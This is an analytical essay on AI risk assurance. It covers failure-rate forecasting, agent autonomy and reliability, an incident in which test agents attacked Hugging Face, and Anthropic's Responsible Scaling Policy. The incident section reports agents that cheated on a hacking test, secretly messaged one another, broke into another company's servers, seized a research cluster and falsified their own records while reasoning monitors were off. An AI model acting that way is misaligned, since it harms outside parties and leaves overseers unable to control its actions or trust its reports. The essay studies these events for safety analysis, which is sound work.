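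Multiplying the average failure rate by the number of queries is even less reliable when people want a harmful answer, because they look for the worst query instead of sending an average one. Rewording a question can change the failure rate even without harmful intent. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst paraphrase.

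An attacker can also keep trying. A query that works on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. Once someone posts a query that works online, it is no longer rare. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that people don't adapt in this way, so they are probably too low for a determined group of attackers.

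### Learning from failures in use

Wide use also reveals failures, which developers can then fix. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that appeared when staff used the model. Anthropic then added training exercises that penalised the model for taking permissions it did not have, using destructive workarounds and going beyond its task. It deliberately made these exercises different from its tests so that later test results would still be informative.

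The benefit can be large. Let p be the failure rate, N the number of completions a day, d the share of failures that somebody notices and reports, and t the days that the developer needs to fix or withdraw the model after the first report. The average number of failures before the problem ends is then about

1/d + N × p × t.

Suppose a model fails on 2 in a million completions and 1 in 10 failures is reported. The first report then comes after ten failures on average, however widely people use the model. With a million completions a day, that takes five days, and six more failures occur during a three-day repair. With a billion a day, it takes about seven minutes, but 6,000 more failures occur during the same repair. If the developer can switch the feature off within an hour, that number falls to about 83. Without any repair, a billion completions a day would produce 730,000 failures in a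 year. Developers of widely used models can therefore discover rare failures quickly, but they need to be able to switch off the affected feature just as quickly.

This works well for frequent, reversible harms, such as calculator hacking, invented facts or deleted files that have backups. Replay can predict many of them, users or monitors will soon notice the rest, and the early victims can recover. It is much harder to justify for frequent but irreversible harms, such as wrong drug doses, because the first ten failures may kill ten people. In such cases, a developer can run the model alongside doctors who don't act on its advice until its error rate is known.

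Learning from use fails for rare and irreversible harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that copies itself beyond its developer's control, because the first case may be a catastrophe that no repair would undo. The value of d may also be close to zero. Anthropic acknowledges that heavy use of its earlier models without signs of hidden goals would be weak evidence about a model that had decided not to risk getting caught.

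Laboratory forecasts can use near misses that researchers could never allow in public, because a dangerous answer in a test harms nobody. But researchers can count only the near misses that their queries provoke. A developer worried about a failure that might happen once in a billion uses would still need other reasons to believe that the model could not cause it, or that something else would stop it in time.

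## Long autonomous tasks and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A person who asks a chatbot a question can read the answer before acting on it, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, before anyone looks at its work. Autonomy requires more assurance because more can go wrong between human checks and because autonomous agents can often reach more things that matter.

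*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without user involvement. It sets out five levels, each named after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who gives feedback while the agent plans and acts. The user is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

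An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that works all day without supervision has high autonomy, but it can do little damage if its only tool is a calculator. The assurance an agent requires depends on both its supervision and its tools.

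### More steps between checks

If an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and it gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, it completes a 1,000-step task about 37 per cent of the time. To complete the same task 99 per cent of the time, it needs about 99.999 per cent reliability per step, or one error in 100,000 steps instead of one in 1,000.

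| Steps in the task | Chance of success at 99.9% per step | Error rate per step needed for 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 1 million |

Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so one wrong step need not ruin a task. A failed task may also only waste time. But the same arithmetic applies to harmful errors, since an agent that takes ten times as many steps has about ten times as many chances to make one.

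Human checks can stop errors from building up. Suppose a reviewer checks the 1,000-step task after every 100 steps, catches nine in ten of the faulty stretches and has the agent redo them. The whole task then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without the reviews.

If the reviewer leaves, the agent has to meet a stricter standard by itself. When a reviewer catches a share c of all errors,

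tolerable error rate for the agent = tolerable rate of uncaught errors ÷ (1 − c).

A company that can accept one wrong payment in 100,000 can use an agent that gets one in 10,000 wrong, as long as a reviewer catches nine errors in ten. Without the reviewer, the agent can get no more than one in 100,000 wrong. Review can also become less effective even if the agent's level of autonomy stays the same. An approver who has seen hundreds of correct requests may stop reading them closely, and if the share of errors caught falls from nine in ten to five in ten, five times as many get through.

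### More within reach

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The same action would have done almost no harm on a disposable copy. If wider access makes an error 100 times as harmful, the tolerable error rate falls by a factor of 100.

These factors multiply. Suppose an agent used to draft changes for an engineer to check, and now makes them directly on a live system. Losing the engineer's check lowers the tolerable error rate by a factor of ten, and the greater harm from each error lowers it by another factor of 100. If the agent also makes ten times as many changes, the assurance gap grows by a factor of 10,000 in total, even though the model is the same.

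### Capability and reliability

The most widely used measure of how well agents handle long tasks comes from METR, the organisation whose staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it will succeed four times in five. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data:

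| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 could handle tasks more than twice as long as Opus 4.5 could at 50 per cent success, but only about 40 per cent longer at 80 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview could plausibly be from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The figures also depend on METR's methods. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Still, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which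 introduced the measure, had already found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons.

Much useful work needs 99 per cent success or better. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a way to estimate it. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for any success rate q is

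horizon at q = 50 per cent horizon × ln q ÷ ln 0.5.

This makes the 80 per cent horizon about a third of the 50 per cent one, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. For the early Mythos Preview, the horizon would fall from 17.4 hours at 50 per cent to 15 minutes at 99 per cent. Ord pointed out that this pattern would arise if a task consisted of many steps that all had to succeed, as in the pⁿ calculation.

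However, the ratios in the table are all larger than the ratio of three that Ord's model predicts. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that agents therefore do better on very long tasks than he had thought, and worse on short ones. With the typical rate of decline that Hamilton found, the 99 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview would be about one minute. Another curve that fits the data slightly better gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

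The apparent decline could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents fail early on hard tasks, so the runs still going later are mostly on easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the risk of failure within each task could be falling, constant or even rising when METR's curve puts the 80 per cent horizon below a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, as it does for every model in the table. The explanation matters to operators because they can use testing to find the kinds of task an agent always fails and keep the agent away from them, but they have to check for random failures every time.

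In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps shared by the short and long versions of a task. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. So multiplying step reliabilities measured on short tasks, as in the first table, may overstate how well an agent will do on long ones.

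Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, one in customer service and one in general research, and ran each task five times. One of their twelve measures, consistency, can differ between agents with the same average success. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth has a consistency of 1, the maximum. An agent that has a 90% chance of solving each task has the same average success but a consistency of 0.64.

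Over those two years, the models' success rates rose much faster than their overall reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all in research. Many models handled technical faults well but still had trouble when the researchers reworded an instruction. The improvements included a closer match between the models' stated confidence and their results, and fewer broken rules in customer service among the newest models. The study covers only two sets of tasks, one of which had 26 tasks after flawed ones were removed. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, because an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system".

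Long tasks also give agents more opportunities to cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's 50 per cent horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in a much more serious case of cheating.

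### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI intended them to work separately and without access to the wider internet. OpenAI did not apply all the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to see what the models were capable of.

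According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. On 8 July, agents that were stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They divided the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group.

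About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for its internal messaging and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

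The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already found the hidden data by cheating, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had found it. The attack therefore did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking". Others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

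Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. The monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on 16 July. A security alert on 19 July started the investigation that uncovered the attack, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messaging.

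The incident did little direct damage and did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. It had a larger effect on the company's own work. OpenAI isolated the research model, paused one stage of training for its latest models and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

METR's account is independent but limited. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the records they checked were false in places, because the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions. Records of an agent's actions are a major source of evidence about its safety, so such tampering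 weakens achieved assurance well beyond this incident.

OpenAI had judged the danger by the systems it intended the agents to reach. An isolated agent on a practice task can harm almost nothing outside the test, so it needs little assurance. But these agents could also reach another company's servers, which called for much more assurance. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it underestimated how severe a failure could be and so set itself too low a standard.

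The number of agents mattered too, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board, a run of 20,000 agents would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one such agent. Other agents could then find the board and join in, so the failures were far from independent.

### Amodei's counterfactual

Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a group of agents with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow the growth of capabilities.

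As a claim about required assurance, his argument keeps the chance of an attempt the same but raises the chance that it succeeds and the harm it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the July incident cost $10 million in total and that a more capable group would cause $100 billion in damage. Such incidents would then have to become 10,000 times rarer to keep the expected loss the same. Without better evidence of safety, the assurance gap would grow by the same factor.

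The argument assumes that misalignment will not decrease, and there is some evidence that it has. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But if the test had 1,000 runs, finding no violations would show only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000, which is too weak an assurance for an outcome as bad as the one Amodei describes. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also warned that much better behaviour in future models could be concerning, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

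Amodei also assumes that more capable agents would do more harm, but that depends on what the agents are trying to do. Agents trying to pass a test have no obvious reason to take over the internet, and more capable ones might have worked out that they already had what they needed. However, OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Greater ability would also not have removed the original pressure, because METR found that some of the tasks were impossible.

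A sceptic could reply that the damage was small and that the cause was ordinary carelessness, which OpenAI can correct. OpenAI's later tests suggest that its standard instructions and software for ChatGPT can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On this view, the incident shows what happens when a company tests hacking agents without its usual protections, and provides little evidence about models in normal use.

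This is a strong reply if the potential harm grows by less than the safeguards reduce the risk. In the illustration, the harm grows 10,000-fold, so a hundredfold reduction in risk would still leave a 100-fold increase overall. Safeguards also help only where a company uses them. If they made attacks 100 times rarer but were missing from 5 per cent of otherwise similar runs, the overall risk would fall only about 17-fold. About two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, METR had counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models as reassuring, but that monitoring did not cover the tests that went wrong. OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which models of this level use tools.

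The small damage is also weak evidence about how bad the next incident could be. OpenAI's response did not limit the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack had died down about six days before the alert, after many of the agents' runs ended. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of developers or users. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. If 50 comparable incidents all ended without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule would still put the upper bound on the share of such incidents that are catastrophic at 6 per cent, and only for models about as capable as those involved.

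METR judged in its June report that limited capability did more than alignment to keep the risk of a catastrophic loss of control low, which gives Amodei's argument some support. If that is right, the protection will weaken as models improve. His timetable is much more doubtful. The incident shows that agents would attack a company they had no permission to access, but it does not show how much harder it would be to seize and hold millions of computers while their owners, perhaps with AI systems of their own, tried to take them back.

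## Required and promised safeguards in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

If limited ability does more than alignment to keep today's models from causing a catastrophe, developers need to decide in advance which safeguards they will want for more capable models. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a plan, in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Since February 2026, the policy has included an unusual table in which Anthropic lists the safeguards that would keep these risks reliably low if the whole industry adopted them, alongside what it plans to do itself.

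### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. The Level 2 safeguards were close to what the company already did. A model needed Level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse significantly more likely or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic had not yet defined Level 4 but promised to do so before building a model that needed Level 3. If its models improved faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place, it would pause training or delay release.

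Anthropic built in a margin because a model might cross a threshold between two rounds of testing. It planned to test whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and aimed for the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the level of concern. A model just below the warning level in one round could therefore reach at most two thirds of the level of concern before the next. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because, according to the change history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to determine how large the margin should be.

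The promise to pause always had an exception, which grew broader over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help to prevent. From the second version of the policy on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached one of the thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protection.

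Many people nevertheless took the promise as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. He says he wanted the policies to push companies to work on safeguards and to give regulators tested practices to copy, and that bringing about a voluntary pause was never a main goal.

### Level 3 as a precaution

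Anthropic activated Level 3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its AI helping a person with basic scientific training to make a chemical or biological weapon was low. It had not shown that the AI could do this. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky said there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

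This is how a rule based on assurance should work, because the safeguards came into force when Anthropic could no longer be confident that risk was low, without waiting for proof of danger. But it also showed a difficulty with pausing development on the same basis. Karnofsky describes a wide grey zone in which a developer can't show that risk is low or convince others that it is high. A company that paused in that zone would have little evidence to persuade competitors or governments to follow.

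The Level 3 safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways around the blocks. They also include security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes the weights harder to steal because they are so large.

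Karnofsky thinks the policy gave Anthropic better protection against jailbreaks than it would otherwise have had, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is less sure that the protection was worth everything the company put into it.

Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model barely changed the risk. That argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky adds that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. When a developer lowers a standard just before it takes effect, outsiders have trouble telling whether the developer now understands the threat better or has missed a deadline.

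### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. It dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The change depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. Absolute risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, whether from one developer's models or from the whole industry. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to what the others already impose. Suppose that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently of one another. The industry's absolute risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe, is

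1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If one developer stops, the other four still leave a risk of 7.8 per cent, so the marginal risk from that developer is less than two percentage points. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that a company that did this alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

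In the example, suppose the developer that pauses was a good influence on the others, and that without it the chance of a catastrophe from each of them rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The total risk is then 9.6 per cent again, so the pause has not reduced it. If the others stay as careful as before, the pause removes nearly a fifth of the risk, and if they take it as a warning and become more careful, it removes more. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. This is plausible, but Anthropic itself grants that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

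Each of the five developers can also truthfully make the same argument, that stopping would remove less than two percentage points of risk, so all five carry on and together impose a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and has adopted rules to limit the use of marginal risk as an excuse. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects board members, must approve the decision. The company must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

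Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone in building a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor is careless, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy.

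### Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current in early December. Its table has four thresholds: two on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned AI and one on automated research.

The threshold for misaligned AI, which version 3.0 called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. They must also have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now this applies mainly to AI used inside AI companies, where it might interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

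The recommendation for the industry is that a developer "should make a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the danger is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the AI can't do. Later it will probably need some combination of four things:

- divisions between internal systems, limits on access and reviews of code, so that AI has few chances to do damage
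- tests showing that the AI could not carry out irreversible sabotage, which usually means sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring of the AI's behaviour inside the company, or restrictions on its use
- evidence that the AI lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users

For this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk in regular Risk Reports. It expects to keep meeting the industry standard but does not guarantee that it will, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

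The recommendation therefore calls for a developer to reach a level of assurance, while Anthropic's plan commits it only to reporting the level it has reached. Anthropic would keep that commitment even if it reported that it could not make a strong argument.

Anthropic also does not define a strong argument. In April it gave ratings of moderate or weak to its reasons for thinking that Claude Mythos Preview would not cause serious harm, and the policy does not explain how to decide whether several moderate reasons add up to a strong one. Aviation regulators, by contrast, would specify a failure rate. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulations with shared standards of evidence.

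### Automated research

The automated research threshold covers AI that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power. Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest there and faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross it. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without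 significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9, then double the rate means two years' gains in one, or

9 × 9 = 81.

Constant or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but research by AI systems keeps it constant. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a flat trend may well stay flat. But if AI systems do much of a company's research, they have many chances to influence its safety evidence, however fast the field is moving. The company would then have to rely on the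 threshold for misaligned AI to trigger the right safeguards.

This is how the industry standard and Anthropic's plan compare once a model crosses the threshold:

| Source of danger | What a developer should be able to argue | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, including teams backed by leading states | Neither using its products nor stealing its models makes them significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | "Moonshot" research projects on security, and an internal team that finds jailbreaks better than its outside bounty hunters |
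| Insiders, including the chief executive | Even a malicious employee with full access gains no significant help in causing a catastrophe | An "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats |
| The AI systems | They have no dangerous goals, from deliberate or accidental training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own | Systematic alignment tests that include study of the models' inner workings and attempts to defeat the tests |

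Anthropic would also report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with a review by at least one independent expert body.

Anthropic's plan addresses every danger on the list, but in it Anthropic mostly promises work rather than results. The logs, for example, would help catch a malicious insider, but the standard also calls for controls that even the chief executive can't bypass. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a result for one promise, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which met its goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic compared the system with bounty programmes it had run against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. This is progress, but less than the standard requires, because a team backed by a leading state would have far more resources than the bounty hunters.

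The March 2025 version of the policy was stricter in one respect. Williams and Freund point out that it had an earlier threshold, for AI that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once its AI reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the commitment.

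### Evidence that the AI may have altered

The industry recommendations become harder to meet with each threshold, because developers have to guard against stronger opponents and can assume less.

| Threshold | Whom the argument must cover | What it will probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Safeguards that are hard to get around reliably, and precautions against opportunistic theft |
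| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-funded and well-staffed groups | The same measures to a higher standard |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI systems | At first, limits on what the AI can do; later, monitoring and evidence of its propensities |
| Automated research | Leading states, company insiders and the AI systems | All of these to a greater degree, and a check on whether AI has manipulated the evidence |

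By the time AI automates research, it may also do much of its own risk assessment, and it may be very good at deception. Anthropic therefore asks for "very high evidentiary standards", with careful analysis of the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it.

A developer can usually make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it, but that fails if the same AI could have altered all of it. If three independent tests would each miss a model's hidden goal one time in ten, all three would miss it one time in 1,000. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that the model has rigged all three, the chance of missing the goal rises to about 1 in 90, and adding tests that the model could rig in the same way would barely reduce it. Tampering is already a practical concern, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their records.

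The table has no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions of the policy listed hacking as a capability under active assessment, but version 3.0 dropped it without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic had come to think hacking was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. If so, that judgement has looked less sound since the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Amodei began to warn of AI systems taking over the internet. The threshold for misaligned AI would cover some cyberattacks, but not those by people using a model that follows their instructions.

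### Security that nobody can yet provide

Anthropic says the industry will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for novel weapons and automated research. The RAND Corporation grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by which attackers it would stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. SL4 protects against most theft attempts by states with strong hacking abilities, and SL5 protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

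Anthropic's policy does not mention SL5, but its standard may require it. At the automated research threshold, a developer has to argue that model theft will not help anyone, even teams backed by leading states, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic adds that the necessary security depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an attacker's best efforts, which SL4 is not designed to withstand.

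According to Karnofsky, SL5 is not currently possible. He relies on RAND, which reached the same conclusion and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states in that time, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

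Here the required level of security is higher than the attainable one. The moonshot projects are a sensible response because they are meant to find better methods, but their success isn't guaranteed. An international agreement could also close the gap by lowering the required level. Under Anthropic's recommendations, countries and companies that join a credible safety regime need not count as threats to one another's model weights, so each new member would reduce the number of attackers that security must stop.

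The case is clearest for theft of model weights by states. Karnofsky is unsure whether protecting weights should come before less glamorous improvements to general security, many of which would help against a wider range of threats.

### The case against dropping the pause

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Keeping the promise would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. They do not think a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release will have the same effect.

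They also thought the change would damage trust. Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firm, so people had less reason to believe the new ones. Other companies might also follow its example. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. thezvi puts this objection more bluntly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

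In some of their criticisms, Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's reasoning but ask for more. They argue that if the real problem is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made promises that would be easy to keep whatever its competitors do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They also say Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

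The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, SL4 security moved from the company's commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Both policies might lead to the same safeguards in the end, but under the new one Anthropic needs a reason to strengthen its safeguards rather than a reason to weaken them.

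### Why GovAI's authors became more favourable

Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and the exception had already made the promise conditional. After closer study, they saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and honour it, which in the company's view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and offer something else in return.

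Their reasoning depends partly on an incentive the old policy created. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinously expensive safeguard or a pause, a company has a strong motive not to declare that its model has crossed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure inside Anthropic when judging what models could do and whether safeguards were on track. He doesn't think it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. But a developer that doesn't admit a gap to itself is in a worse position than one that does, because it may not try to close the gap.

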